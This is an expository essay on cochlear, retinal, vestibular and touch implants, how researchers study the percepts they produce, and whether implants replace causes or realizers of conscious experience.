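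### Does imitating natural activity make touch feel more natural?

If the unnatural pattern makes artificial touch feel strange, a closer imitation of natural activity should feel less strange. *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation* (2025) describes a direct test of this in three people who could still feel part of one hand. The researchers pressed on that part and then asked which of two kinds of stimulation felt more like the real press. It is an open question how well such judgements measure naturalness.

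In the simpler version, the researchers varied the strength of the pulses on one electrode to imitate the natural rise and fall in activity. This felt more like the real press than the ordinary pattern did on only 32% of the electrodes. The other version used four electrodes and varied both the strength and the rate of the pulses. Participants judged it more like the press for 75% of the electrode groups. Both versions needed less charge than ordinary stimulation to produce an equally intense sensation, so participants were not just choosing the pattern with more current.

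These results support imitating the natural response, but only when the stimulation copies several of its features. They do not show which feature mattered most, because the second version changed both the number of electrodes and the pulse rate. A pattern can also feel more realistic than another and still not feel much like a real press. *Biomimetic spatiotemporal microstimulation of the human somatosensory cortex for restoring touch* describes patterns based on recordings of a participant's own cortex during real touches. In early tests, these patterns felt more realistic than ordinary stimulation, but no imitation has yet produced fully realistic touch.

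Living neurons carry the activity in both natural and artificial touch, so the remaining strangeness is not evidence that touch needs them. A more likely explanation is that a few dozen electrodes cannot make thousands of different cells fire as a real object would.

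## How can we find out what an artificial percept is like?

Only the user has a given artificial percept, so everyone else must infer what it is like from what the user says and does. A free description can reveal a great deal about the percept's quality, but it is much harder to check than a yes-or-no answer, which reveals almost nothing about quality.

### Noticing a percept and telling two apart

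In a detection test, the person says whether anything appeared. *What do blind people “see” with retinal prostheses?* (Erickson-Davis and Korzybska, 2021) describes a man's first session with a new retinal implant. The staff tested one electrode ten times, and each time he said correctly whether they had stimulated it. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts, so he was almost certainly noticing an effect of the current.

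A detection test is unreliable if participants can tell from another cue when stimulation occurs. In another man's first session, a beep accompanied each stimulation, so he could have answered from the beep alone. He also tried to work out what he ought to see, asking whether a light could be on the left when the implant was on the right. In tests of their cortical implant, Fernández and colleagues played the same tone on sham trials, so the tone didn't reveal whether stimulation had occurred.

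In a discrimination test, the person compares two percepts. Adel, Nagel and colleagues (2019), in *Pitch Matching in Cochlear Implant Users With Single-Sided Deafness*, played pulses on pairs of electrodes and asked 13 listeners which sounded higher. They ranked eight electrodes by comparing each new one with the middle of the existing ranking, then with the middle of the half it belonged to, and so on until it had a place. This method can show that electrode 6 sounds higher than electrode 1, but not how high either sounds, or whether the listener is comparing pitch rather than another quality, such as brightness.

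A cochlear implant user can follow speech well in a quiet room and still find that it sounds bad. AIP Publishing describes a study of 41 users in which speech recognition scores correlated with ratings of sound quality only in noisy conditions.

### Matching and scaling

Matching links a private percept to a sound other people can hear. If a listener says that an electrode produces the same pitch as a 500-hertz tone in the other ear, anyone can play that tone and hear the pitch. But the listener may not be comparing the two. Adel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one person matched the same electrode to frequencies more than two-thirds of an octave apart, depending on which tones the experimenters offered.

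*Temporal Pitch Perception of Multi-Channel Stimuli by Cochlear-Implant Users* explains how this could happen. With tones from 200 to 800 hertz, a listener who is unsure of the implant's pitch might call any tone in the upper half of that range "higher", and would then seem to match the electrode to about 400 hertz. With tones from 400 to 1,600 hertz, the same habit would produce a match of about 800 hertz. Letting listeners adjust the tone themselves does not solve the problem, because their final choice can depend on the starting tone.

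Adel and colleagues therefore began each search at a random frequency and made large jumps between trials. They also had the listeners match one natural sound to another, to check that they could do the task. Even so, listeners chose higher frequencies when the comparison was a buzzy band of sound, designed to imitate the broad effect of an electrode, than when it was a pure tone.

Matching whole sentences gives listeners more features to adjust. Dorman and colleagues checked their sentence-matching procedure on people with two normal ears. Two listeners matched each of ten distorted sentences. One sentence had no frequencies below 300 or above 2,500 hertz, and its voice pitch was 10 hertz lower than in the original.

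The listeners' close matches are good evidence that people can pick out several distortions at once. The evidence would be stronger if the team had compared the settings of each match with those of its target instead of judging by ear.

Scaling measures how strong a quality is. Dorman and colleagues asked 18 implant users to rate how muffled a man's voice sounded, from 0 to 10, as the researchers amplified the middle frequencies by different amounts. The average rating fell from 5.9 with no amplification to 2.1 with the most, and three people gave the strongest setting a 0. Only three of the 18 had single-sided deafness, so the method also works for people who have no normal ear for comparison. But two people may give different ratings to the same degree of muffling, and a voice that is not at all muffled can still sound strange in other ways.

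### Drawing

A drawing can reveal a shape that nobody expected, such as the streaks that Argus II users drew. Choosing from ready-made shapes is less informative, because even the closest match may be very different from the percept. The man who detected all ten stimulations described his first percept as "half circles within circles", bright yellow, flickering and moving to the right. The staff then handed him boards with cut-out circles, ovals and rods. He said none was quite right, but an oblong rod about 5 centimetres long came closest.

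The staff then repeated the same stimulation on the same electrode, and this time he reported a dimmer shape only 2 centimetres long. A single drawing or choice may therefore reflect what a person perceived on one occasion rather than a stable property of the electrode.

### From similarity ratings to a map

Similarity judgments do not require the person to name or draw anything. Suppose a listener hears the sounds from four electrodes, A to D, in pairs and rates how different each pair sounds from 0 to 10. These invented ratings show how to turn the answers into a map:

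| Pair | A–B | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D | C–D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

We can treat each rating as a distance and place B three units to the right of A. C has to be four units from A and five from B. The three points cannot lie on one line, because the longest distance would then be 3 + 4 = 7, not 5. Since 3² + 4² = 5², C fits directly above A. D has to be five units from A, four from B and three from C, which puts it directly above B, so the four sounds form a rectangle.

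The listener's percepts must therefore differ in at least two ways, one between A and B and another between A and C. The map does not show what those ways are, although researchers might find that one goes with pitch and the other with brightness. The map's orientation is also arbitrary, as *Preattentive processing of emotional musical tones* notes about its own map, because turning or flipping the rectangle leaves every distance the same.

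Real ratings rarely fit exactly, so a computer uses a technique called multidimensional scaling to look for the arrangement whose distances come closest to them. Listeners have to judge many pairs. In *Perception of stochastic envelopes by normal-hearing and cochlear-implant listeners*, nine sounds made 81 ordered pairs, and five repetitions of each made 405 trials.

Maps can reveal structure in experience that the physical stimulus lacks. Wavelengths of light run in a line from short to long, but similarity judgments arrange colours in a ring. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, give this example and a less successful one, Henning's 1916 map of smells onto a prism with six corners. Henning began by assuming that there were six basic smells, based on descriptions that he and two collaborators made during a walk in a botanical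 garden. Paßler and Doerig stress that even a good map represents people's reports and is only a proxy for the structure of their experience.

### When words and matches disagree

Free description lets people mention anything they notice, but the same word can mean different things. At a hearing centre in Hanover, 255 cochlear implant users chose from 25 adjectives to describe how their implant sounded after an average of four to eight years of use, and how they remembered it sounding just after activation. Dorman and colleagues report that the share choosing "clear" rose from about 20% to 66%.

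Over time, fewer people used words for a high-pitched sound, such as "metallic" and "Mickey Mouse-like". At first, 46% of people with the longest electrode arrays used them, compared with 66% and 72% of people with the other two makes of implant. Years later, the three groups no longer differed. This is surprising because the electrodes had not moved, and their position affects the sound.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because a voice can be clear and still sound abnormal, as Mickey Mouse's and Darth Vader's do. Only 29% to 42% of users, depending on the make, chose "clear" without also choosing a word for some kind of distortion.

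Dorman, Natale and colleagues (2022), in *Upward Shifts in the Internal Representation of Frequency Can Persist*, collected both descriptions and matches from five women with single-sided deafness and fairly short arrays. After 39 months, one of them called the sound of her implant "clear, crisp, detailed, dynamic, full, lush, normal, rich". Yet the voice she matched it to, with a rating of 9.8 out of 10, was far from normal:

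| Feature | Change to the natural voice |
| --- | --- |
| Pitch | 80 hertz higher, or about eight semitones |
| Intonation | A quarter of its usual range |
| Formants | 100 hertz higher |
| Smearing | High |
| Frequencies below 400 hertz | Filtered out |
| Timbre | Metallic |

Three of the other four women also chose "normal" and matched the implant to altered voices, but they combined "normal" with words such as "tinny", "boomy" or "computer-like".

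Dorman and colleagues think the distortions remain but become less noticeable. A new implant can make a friend sound like a stranger. The altered voice becomes familiar after the user has heard it many times while looking at the friend's face, and the brain processes familiar voices differently from unfamiliar ones. "Normal" may mean that people sound the way the user expects them to. Hearing a natural voice right after the altered one makes the distortions noticeable again. On this view, the descriptions and the matches are both correct.

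Dennison and colleagues instead take the questionnaire results as a sign of significant neural adaptation, which could mean that the sound itself improved. The five women's matches suggest otherwise. The woman who called her implant "normal" had also made a match less than three months after activation, with the same 80-hertz rise in pitch but less smearing and completely normal intonation. The formants in her match had moved slightly closer to normal by the second test, but the matches showed little sign overall that the sound had become natural.

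Faulty memory could also explain part of the questionnaire result. Users described the early sound years later, and people who feel they have adapted well may remember the beginning as worse than it was. But faulty memory can't explain why someone would call the present sound normal yet match it to a high, metallic voice.

The matching procedure might exaggerate the distortions. Switching between an implant and a normal ear draws attention to differences that may not matter in daily life, and a listener may accept some alterations because the experimenter keeps offering them. However, each session began with the unaltered sentence in both ears, so a listener who heard no difference could have said so, as two of Kopsch and colleagues' participants did.

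The salience explanation fits this evidence best, but we still don't know what the woman hears on an ordinary day. She may hear a metallic voice and pay no attention to that quality, or the voice may not sound metallic to her until she compares it with a natural one. Her description and her match are compatible with both possibilities.

### What users of retinal implants describe

Cochlear implant users often come to call their hearing normal, but the retinal implant users whom Erickson-Davis and Korzybska studied continued to describe their vision as fundamentally different from natural sight. The researchers interviewed 16 users in Paris and London and observed their training. Each had an Argus II or an IRIS II, a similar implant with 150 electrodes.

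When the staff stimulated single electrodes, one person saw "cheese puffs" whizzing sideways, another saw "exploding, pink popcorn", and a third saw red diamonds. With the camera on, people described fireworks, Christmas lights and flashing lights. French participants usually adopted their therapists' words, such as "flashes" and "signals", so their shared vocabulary is not strong evidence that their percepts were alike.

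In training, users learned what Erickson-Davis and Korzybska call a "lexicon of flashes". A therapist might place a white ball on a black table and have the user scan it with the camera and then feel it, until the user learned which flashes went with a ball. Outdoors, one man recognized a tree from a vertical line with many small flashes above it. A woman worked out that she was looking at a car from the different brightness of its bumper, bonnet and windscreen. When a user says "I see a car", they may be reporting a conclusion rather than how the car looks. One of the more successful users said that the lines in a test pattern did not look the way he remembered lines. He had learned to call them lines because he knew they were supposed to be lines.

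All the users and therapists said that the percepts stayed the same over time while the users got better at interpreting them. That judgment also relies on memory, but it came from people who had reason to be positive, since many were reluctant to complain because they hoped to receive the next generation of implant.

Even the word "see" can be misleading. *A case study in phenomenology of visual experience with retinal prosthesis* (Maimon, Yizhar and colleagues, 2022) describes GB, a man who became completely blind at 44. He received an Argus II and later trained for about nine months with the EyeMusic, a device that scans each image from left to right and converts its shapes and colours into a sequence of musical sounds.

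GB said of the implant, which stimulated his retina, "I usually don't say that I see", and he preferred to say that he could "distinguish" things. But he did speak of seeing with the EyeMusic, which used his ears. After identifying a banana in one training session, he later said it had been clear to him that what he saw was a banana. His choice of words therefore did not depend on which sense organ the device used.

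The researchers also asked him to locate people and objects. He was right in 16 of 20 trials with the EyeMusic, 14 of 28 with the implant and 22 of 27 with both. By guessing, he would have been right about a third of the time. These informal trials show that he could use both devices, but they can't show which was better, because the mix of tasks differed.

Philosophers disagree about whether devices like the EyeMusic produce visual experiences or sounds that people learn to interpret. GB's case does not resolve this, because he could see earlier in life and still has vivid visual imagery. He said he immediately saw yellow when someone mentioned it. If someone knocked on a door he knew was brown, he would see it as brown, although he said he was imagining this. He may also have been reluctant to say that he saw with the implant because it was tiring to use. The picture disappeared if he stopped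 moving his head for two seconds.

### Same relations, different quality?

Two people's percepts might differ even if all these methods agreed. In the map of four electrodes, swapping A with D and B with C leaves all six distances unchanged. If one person heard electrode A the way another heard D, with the other electrodes swapped to match, their ratings would be identical. Words would not reveal the difference either. As *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence* (2024) points out, two people could consistently give the same names to the same things even if their experiences were inverted.

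Pairing one point on the map with a known quality reduces the number of possibilities. *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness* (2017) uses the example of a square, whose corners can trade places in eight ways without changing which ones are neighbours. Fixing one corner leaves two possibilities, and fixing a neighbouring corner as well leaves one. A person with single-sided deafness can fix points by matching electrodes to natural sounds. But this only relates the implant to that person's natural hearing, which might still differ from everyone else's.

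Structuralists reply that the quality of an experience consists in its relations to other experiences. Paßler and Doerig explain that, on this view, nobody can describe the experience of blue in isolation, but people can say that it is more like purple than like orange. Two experiences with all the same relations then cannot differ in quality, so the supposed swap would only change the labels on the same set of experiences.

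Structuralists can add that real maps are less symmetrical than a rectangle. Yellows can look brighter than blues, for example, so swapping the two would change how they relate to light and dark colours. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, compared similarity judgments of 93 colours without assuming that one group's red corresponded to another's. The maps of groups with typical colour vision lined up with each other, but not with those of colour-blind people. The University of Tokyo notes that the team has not yet compared individuals this way.

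Critics deny that shared relations prove shared experience, as in IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. More ratings cannot settle the dispute, because both sides can accept that two people's maps match while disagreeing about whether their experiences could still differ. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* found correspondences between the colour judgments of people and those of GPT-4, a language model. A matching map therefore does not by itself show that a system has colour experience.

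Structuralism also implies that an artificial sound can have the same quality as a natural one only if it has the same relations to all of the person's other experiences. When Marozeau and colleagues played tones through implants, the tones sounded much closer together in pitch than they really were. A structuralist would count this compression as a difference in quality, even for a user who calls the implant's sound normal.

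## Does an implant replace what causes an experience or what realizes it?

An artificial percept could be exactly like a natural one and still be no evidence against substrate dependence, because the device might have replaced only a cause of the experience, not what realizes it. Similarly, lighting a fire with an electric spark shows that a match is unnecessary, but the fire still consists of burning fuel.

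The cochlea normally helps cause the experience of hearing a tone, but the experience itself may consist in brain activity that could arise without a cochlea. In *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?*, the philosophers Kiverstein and Farina cite the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who found that stimulating the cortex of conscious epilepsy patients could make them hear something as specific as a Beethoven symphony when no music was playing.

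### The screening-off test

Probability offers a way to make the distinction more exact. A central state, such as a pattern of activity in the auditory cortex, screens off a peripheral state if knowing about the periphery adds nothing once we know the central state:

P(experience | central state, peripheral state) = P(experience | central state).

Suppose a person hears a tone 95% of the time when a certain cortical pattern occurs and never hears it otherwise. Healthy hair cells produce the pattern in 90% of trials, and an implant produces it in 60%. (These numbers are invented.) The person then hears the tone in

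0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 86% of trials with hair cells, and 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% with the implant.

In the trials where the pattern of neural activity occurred, the person heard the tone 95% of the time, with or without working hair cells. The hair cells therefore seem to matter because they produce the pattern. The implant is another way to produce it, so its success is no evidence that anything could replace the neurons in which the pattern occurs.

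Real cases are less clear-cut, because no implant reproduces the natural pattern exactly and nobody can measure the whole central state. Measuring only part of it can mislead. In Fernández and colleagues' volunteer, for example, extra firing near the electrode did not always come with a phosphene.

Screening off also can't identify the realizer by itself. If someone always reports tones correctly, the brain's command to say "I hear it" predicts the tone perfectly, so it screens off the auditory cortex as well as the ear. But hardly anyone thinks that hearing a tone consists in preparing to speak. The test therefore needs a candidate realizer chosen on other grounds.

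### Ways to identify the realizer

Neuroscientists usually look for a neural correlate of consciousness, the smallest set of neural events sufficient for a given experience. In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2000) explains that requiring the smallest set excludes irrelevant brain activity. The state of a person's whole brain is sufficient for their pain, but most of that state has nothing to do with pain.

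Almost nobody believes that a piece of visual cortex would see anything if someone cut it out, put it in a jar and made it fire in the right way. Chalmers therefore separates a core correlate from the total correlate, which also includes the background conditions that the core needs. The boundary between the two is unclear because it depends on which parts of normal brain function we hold constant when we test whether the core is sufficient for the experience.

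If stimulating a later area produces an experience without the usual activity in an earlier one, the earlier area is probably not part of the experience's neural correlate. By this reasoning, the auditory nerve isn't part of the correlate of hearing, because people can hear through brainstem implants that bypass it. The argument is weaker within the cortex, where connections run in both directions, so stimulating a later area may also activate the earlier one. An experience might also have two correlates, each sufficient on its own, with the earlier area belonging to only one of them.

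The vision scientists Davida Teller and Edward Pugh proposed a similar idea in 1983. They described vision as a chain of maps. The first, M₀, takes light to the states of the photoreceptors, and each later map takes the states of one set of neurons to those of the next. A final map, M*, takes the states of the last set of neurons, which they called the bridge locus, to what the person sees. Within the visual system, only activity in the bridge locus is necessary for the percept. PRIMA stimulates bipolar cells, early in this chain, and a visual cortex implant stimulates neurons much later in it, but neither replaces M*.

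In *Three comments on Teller’s “bridge locus”*, the neuroscientist Movshon (2013) doubts that the chain has a last link. At least two thirds of the possible connections between visual areas exist, so signals can take many routes, including loops. The best single candidate for a bridge locus in the cortex is MT, an area that responds to visual motion. But in some experiments, the motion people see is the opposite of what activity in MT would predict. Movshon thinks the real bridge may be too spread out for the concept to be useful, though he does not think the concept is false.

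The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker distinguished core from total realizers. *Two Views of Realization* (Wilson, 2001) illustrates the difference with blood pressure. The core realizer of a certain blood pressure is the state of the heart and arteries. The total realizer is the state of the circulatory system that guarantees that pressure, given the right surroundings. Oxygen in the air is also necessary, but only as a background condition. On this account, an artificial heart replaces part of the core realizer, while an oxygen mask only supplies a background condition. The question is whether implants are more like the artificial heart or the oxygen mask.

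Shoemaker's distinction doesn't answer that question, because what counts as the core depends partly on what we want to know. Wilson defines the core as the part we most readily identify as playing a crucial causal role. A surgeon who wants to know why a patient can't hear might well identify the cochlea as the core.

The philosopher Carl Craver's mutual manipulability test uses experiments instead. A part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and making the whole do it changes the part. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the example of a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. To test whether a certain neuron belongs to the mechanism, researchers can:

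1. touch the head and check that the neuron fires;
2. silence the neuron, touch the head and check that the worm fails to back away;
3. excite the neuron without touching the head and check that the worm backs away.

Critics objected that the original test treated wholes and their parts as causes of each other, although nothing can cause something it contains. Craver and colleagues reply that these experiments test whether the neuron lies causally between the touch and the retreat. They also add a matching condition, which requires the artificial activity to be of the same kind as the natural activity and to overlap with it in strength. A neuron that normally fires in bursts may do something different when an electrode makes it fire steadily.

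Implants in V1 are unlikely to meet that condition, because their electrodes excite cells regardless of which visual features those cells respond to. A phosphene is therefore only weak evidence that the stimulated cells help to realize ordinary sight.

A more basic problem with applying the test to experience is that the result depends on where we assume the mechanism starts. If the mechanism of hearing runs from a sound in the room to the listener's report, the cochlea easily passes as part of it. The cochlea is excluded only if we assume that the mechanism starts further in, but we wanted to use the test to find out where it starts. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the revised test turns constitution into a kind of causation and gives no way to identify what is not a constituent. Both objections matter here because we want to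 separate realizers from mere causes.

### What each device replaces

Despite these uncertainties, most implants are easy to classify. The last column of the table lists the job each device takes over, even if the device does it crudely.

| Device | Bypassed | Driven | Replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cochlear implant | Hair cells | Spiral ganglion neurons | Sound detection by hair cells |
| Auditory brainstem implant | Cochlea and auditory nerve | Neurons of the cochlear nucleus | Sound detection and delivery to the brainstem |
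| Vestibular (balance) implant | Hair cells of the balance organs | Vestibular nerve fibres | Detection of head movement |
| Argus II | Photoreceptors and bipolar cells | Ganglion cells and their axons | Light detection and some retinal processing |
| PRIMA | Photoreceptors | Bipolar cells | Light detection |
| ChrimsonR with goggles | Photoreceptors and bipolar cells | Ganglion cells | Light detection and some retinal processing |
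| MCO-010 | Photoreceptors | Bipolar cells | Light detection |
| Visual cortex implant | Eye, optic nerve and thalamus | Neurons in the visual cortex | Delivery of visual signals to the cortex |
| Touch electrodes in an arm nerve | Receptors in the skin | Nerve fibres | Touch detection |
| Touch electrodes in the thalamus | Skin, nerves, spinal cord and brainstem | Neurons in the thalamus | Touch detection and delivery to the thalamus |
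| Touch cortex implant | The whole pathway from skin to thalamus | Neurons in the somatosensory cortex | Delivery of touch signals to the cortex |

Everything in the last column detects a stimulus or processes and carries signals to the cortex. Few researchers would locate an experience there, so these devices replace causes of experience. The column of driven cells includes harder cases, because electrodes in the cortex may act directly on cells that help to realize the experience.

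### One phosphene, three theories

Whether an electrode in V1 reaches the realizer of a phosphene depends on which theory of consciousness is true.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory of local recurrence holds that a visual experience arises when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. V1 can then be part of the realizer, but only while this loop is active. The first spikes that an electrode evokes would be a cause of the phosphene, and the activity that returns to V1 would be part of the phosphene itself. If the signals sometimes failed to return, that could explain why stimulation did not always produce a phosphene in Fernández and colleagues' volunteer. The theory also fits the finding that activity in V4, a later area, closely tracked whether monkeys detected a phosphene. The philosopher Ned Block has made a similar proposal about MT. Movshon points out that it would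 make the same cells part of the realizer at one moment and not at another.

In global workspace theory, groups of neurons compete, and a signal becomes conscious when the winning group broadcasts it to the systems for reasoning, reporting, planning and memory. Firing that stays in V1 would then be unconscious. If the signal is broadcast, V1 might be part of what realizes the experience, along with other neurons in a group that extends from sensory areas to the front of the brain. An electrode in V1 would therefore stimulate, at most, one end of that group directly.

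Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person has a second state that represents them as being in the first. Many supporters place this second state in the prefrontal cortex. In some versions, what the experience is like depends entirely on the second state, so V1, like the retina, is not part of the realizer. In others, the two states together make up the experience, so V1 may be part of the realizer.

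Experiments on binocular rivalry give some reason to doubt V1's role. Chalmers describes studies in which monkeys were shown a different image in each eye and indicated which one they currently perceived. Many V1 cells kept responding to both images. In the inferior temporal cortex, much further along the visual pathway, almost all the relevant cells responded in line with the image the monkey reported. But a small group of V1 cells might still matter, or V1 might contribute to some aspects of vision and not others.

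All three theories predict phosphenes when activity spreads far enough from V1, so phosphenes alone don't favor any of them. A more informative experiment would block the signals returning to V1 while leaving the outgoing ones intact. Local recurrence theory predicts that a phosphene that depends on that feedback would disappear. Under the other two theories, it could persist if the signal still reached the front of the brain.

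### Driving a cell without replacing it

Even if local recurrence theory is correct and an electrode in V1 does reach the realizer, the phosphene still consists in the activity of living cells. The surgeon adds the electrode, and the neurons around it keep working, except any that the operation damages.

The current itself is unlikely to be part of what realizes the experience. It starts the neural activity and then stops, and some of the spikes that Yun and colleagues recorded in macaques came well after the pulse had ended.

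Optogenetic therapy comes closer to altering what realizes an experience, but it targets cells in the retina. A light-sensitive protein in V1 could become a working part of a cell that helps realize an experience, although the rest of the cell would still be original.

To replace part of a realizer, a device would have to do the job of some of its neurons after they had died or fallen silent. Experimental devices have tried to do this kind of job in a few small circuits. Theorists would disagree about this case too. If an artificial V1 preserved a person's sight, a supporter of local recurrence could say that the device had replaced part of what realizes the experience. A higher-order theorist could reply that it was just another cause of the experience, like an artificial retina.

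### A balance implant that people can hear

If implants replace only what causes an experience, the kind of experience they produce should depend on which living pathway their pulses enter. A device for restoring balance provides an unusual test of this prediction.

Volpe, Vermorken and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual response characterization in acute vestibular implant stimulation*, studied nine people who had lost their sense of balance on both sides and were severely deaf in the implanted ear. Each received a modified cochlear implant with three extra electrodes in the semicircular canals, the loops in the inner ear that detect head rotation. The researchers switched off the cochlear electrodes, stimulated one canal at a time for two seconds, and asked what the person noticed. They increased the current in steps until it became uncomfortable or reached another limit.

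Seven of the nine felt movement, usually in roughly the direction that the stimulated canal normally signals. Six heard sounds, which rose in pitch with the current. All nine felt vibration, which they sometimes had trouble distinguishing from a low hum. As the current increased, they usually felt vibration first and then movement, while sounds tended to appear in the upper half of the current range.

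Volpe and colleagues attribute the sounds to current spreading from the canals to the cochlea. This would explain the rising pitch, because the canal electrodes lie near the high-frequency end of the cochlea. When weak currents stimulated the lateral canal, 78% of the movements people felt were horizontal, compared with 65% for strong currents. Current spread would also explain this difference, since the strong currents may have reached a neighbouring canal.

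The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The team had earlier recorded nerve responses showing that stimulation can spread between the cochlea and the canals at ordinary strengths, but those responses did not predict who heard sounds. Two other groups found that stimulating the balance organs alone produced no sounds, although one used weaker currents and different electrode positions. The team assumed that a sound heard at one current continued at higher ones, even if the person did not report it, which may overstate how common sounds were at the highest currents.

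Still, the same kind of electrical pulse produced a feeling of turning in some cases and a whistle in others. If the team is right about how the current spread, the sensation depended on which nerve fibres it reached. The nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes Müller argued that the nerve, not the stimulus, determines the kind of sensation. The result does not show whether the important difference is in the nerve or in the brain areas it leads to. A brain area also does not always support the same sense. *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, by the philosophers Hurley and Noë, describes how visual cortex can come to support touch in people blind from an early age.

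### Could the device be part of the experience?

All this assumes that what realizes an experience is inside the head, which the philosopher Alva Noë denies. He thinks a brain needs a body and a world to produce the rich, stable experience people normally have, just as an engine must be properly connected to the rest of a car to drive it. If so, a device that connects the brain to the world might be part of what realizes an experience.

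Noë's main example is a camera that controls a grid of vibrating pins on a blind person's back. With practice, users can judge the size and position of distant objects, and they no longer seem to feel only touches on the skin. In *Extended Consciousness*, Wheeler (2015) reconstructs the argument as saying that the experience changes too quickly for the brain to have rewired itself. If nothing relevant has changed in the brain, the change is mysterious unless something outside the brain helps to realize the experience.

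Wheeler replies that a brain can change its activity without changing its wiring. Artificial neural networks can switch to very different behaviour while all their connections stay the same, and the touch cortex might change in a similar way as a user learns. The brain would then differ before and after training, so the argument would no longer present a mystery.

Kiverstein and Farina instead base their argument on skill. When macaques learn to pull in food with a rake, some of their neurons begin to respond to things near the rake's tip as if the rake were part of the arm. Similarly, a trained user stops noticing the vibrations and attends to the objects that cause them. Kiverstein and Farina conclude that the user and the device have become a single system, which realizes the experience.

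Chalmers objected, in correspondence with them, that nobody counts the eyes as part of the neural correlate of consciousness, so a substitute for them should not count either. They answer that the eyes may do more than he supposes, because details such as a camera's resolution affect what the user's experience is like.

But something that only causes an experience can also affect what it is like. Spectacles make the world look sharper, and a longer cochlear implant array can make voices sound lower by changing which nerve fibres fire. A change in the device would support the extended view only if it altered the experience while the brain's activity stayed the same. The cochlear implant results include no such case.

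A person can see a phosphene while sitting still, with no object there to see, but this doesn't refute the extended view outright. Noë allows that a brain cut off from the world might have some kind of experience, though not a normal one, and a few spots of light are far from normal sight. Wheeler argues that if perceiving something requires actually moving and exploring, then a motionless person perceives nothing, which is hard to believe, and that if it requires only being ready to explore, the brain could provide that readiness by itself. Even Hurley and Noë say that their account of how action shapes experience is compatible with experience depending only on neural activity.

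The philosopher Andy Clark, who defends the idea that notebooks and other tools can be part of a person's unconscious mind, thinks consciousness is probably confined to the head. He argues that it depends on signalling too fast for the body and senses to pass on. But he accepts that a brain–machine interface with enough bandwidth could extend consciousness beyond the head. Today's cochlear implants probably have too few channels to do this.

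If the extended view were correct, a cochlear implant could already be part of what realizes hearing. What realizes an experience would then not have to be entirely living tissue, which would refute the strongest form of biological naturalism. But Noë also thinks neural activity is necessary for consciousness, so his view gives no reason to think silicon could replace neurons.

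## How far does the brain adapt to the device?

How well an implant works depends on both the device and the user's nervous system, which changes with use. Plasticity is lasting change in neural responses or connections caused by experience, injury or loss of input. A user may hear well because the implant sends a good signal or because the nervous system has adapted to a poor one. Poor hearing may mean that the signal lacks something necessary for experience, or that the user's neurons have died or never processed sound.

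*Improvement of perceived cochlear implant sound quality through individualized psychoacoustic-based frequency fitting* describes a patient who understood speech better after audiologists matched the implant's frequency bands to the pitches the patient heard. But speech scores usually rise over the first few months anyway, so it is unclear how much the new settings helped, if at all.

Brain tissue may also change before a person receives an implant. The first patient Dorman and colleagues tested had lost the hearing in one ear as a child, and her auditory cortex responded abnormally before surgery. About three years of implant use had partly reversed this abnormality by the time she matched the implant's sound. *Neural alpha oscillations and auditory steady-state responses during adaptation* reports that brain responses became more closely synchronized with fluctuations in sound, especially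 fast ones, between the first and seventh months of implant use.

### Voices that stay too high

Cochlear implants offer a good test of adaptation because they often send sounds to the wrong place. The most extreme mismatch was in the patient whose 291-hertz band reached neurons tuned to about 1,357 hertz:

log₂(1,357 ÷ 291) ≈ 2.2 octaves, or about 27 semitones.

Yet the patient's match raised the pitch of the voice by only 15 hertz, or less than two semitones for a man's voice of about 130 hertz. Dorman and colleagues conclude that some mechanism must compensate for large mismatches.

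Learning is a plausible explanation, but nobody reported a match from just after activation, so the voice may never have sounded much higher. The processor also timed the pulses on the four deepest electrodes to follow the sound's rapid vibration, which may have conveyed a low pitch even though the electrodes were in the wrong place for it. The patient could also still hear sounds naturally up to about 1,000 hertz in the same ear, which may have helped the brain interpret the implant's signal.

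Most users of shorter arrays, whose mismatches were smaller, still needed raised formants after about three years. Dorman and colleagues give individual results for five women with short arrays:

| Listener | Months since activation | Change to formants (hertz) | Change to voice pitch (hertz) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7, then 39 | +150, then +100 | +80, then +80 |
| 2 | 3, then 17 | +100, then +140 | +10, then +10 |
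| 3 | 6, then 30 | +320, then +320 | +10, then +10 |
| 4 | 10, then 41 | 0, then +500 | 0, then +50 |
| 5 | 20, then 47 | +80, then 0 | +30, then +30 |

The change to voice pitch did not shrink for any listener. Listener 4's large increases are less reliable than the other results, because she rated her matches only 7 and 8 out of 10. The first tests also came months after activation, so they would have missed any rapid early adaptation.

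People who are deaf in both ears might adapt more, since these women had a normal ear to rely on. Their average score for understanding sentences through the implant fell from 73% to 63% between the two tests. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the brain may largely ignore an implant's poorer signal when it also receives a better one.

### When an electrode's pitch moves

Experiments with single electrodes have found much larger changes. *Electroacoustic Stimulation* reports that the pitch heard from an electrode shifted by as much as three octaves in some people who combined an implant with natural hearing. The pitch generally moved towards the frequency the processor had assigned to that electrode. In *Changes in Pitch with a Cochlear Implant Over Time*, Reiss, Turner and colleagues argue that such shifts challenge the idea that pitch depends strictly on where the cochlea is stimulated.

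Learning is a better explanation for drift in an electrode's pitch than the death of nearby nerve fibres. In *Plasticity in Human Pitch Perception Induced by Tonotopically Mismatched Electro-Acoustic Stimulation*, Reiss and Turner found that pitch tended to follow the processor's settings when these changed over time, and that the shift reversed direction in some people. Nerve damage would be unlikely to cause such a reversal.

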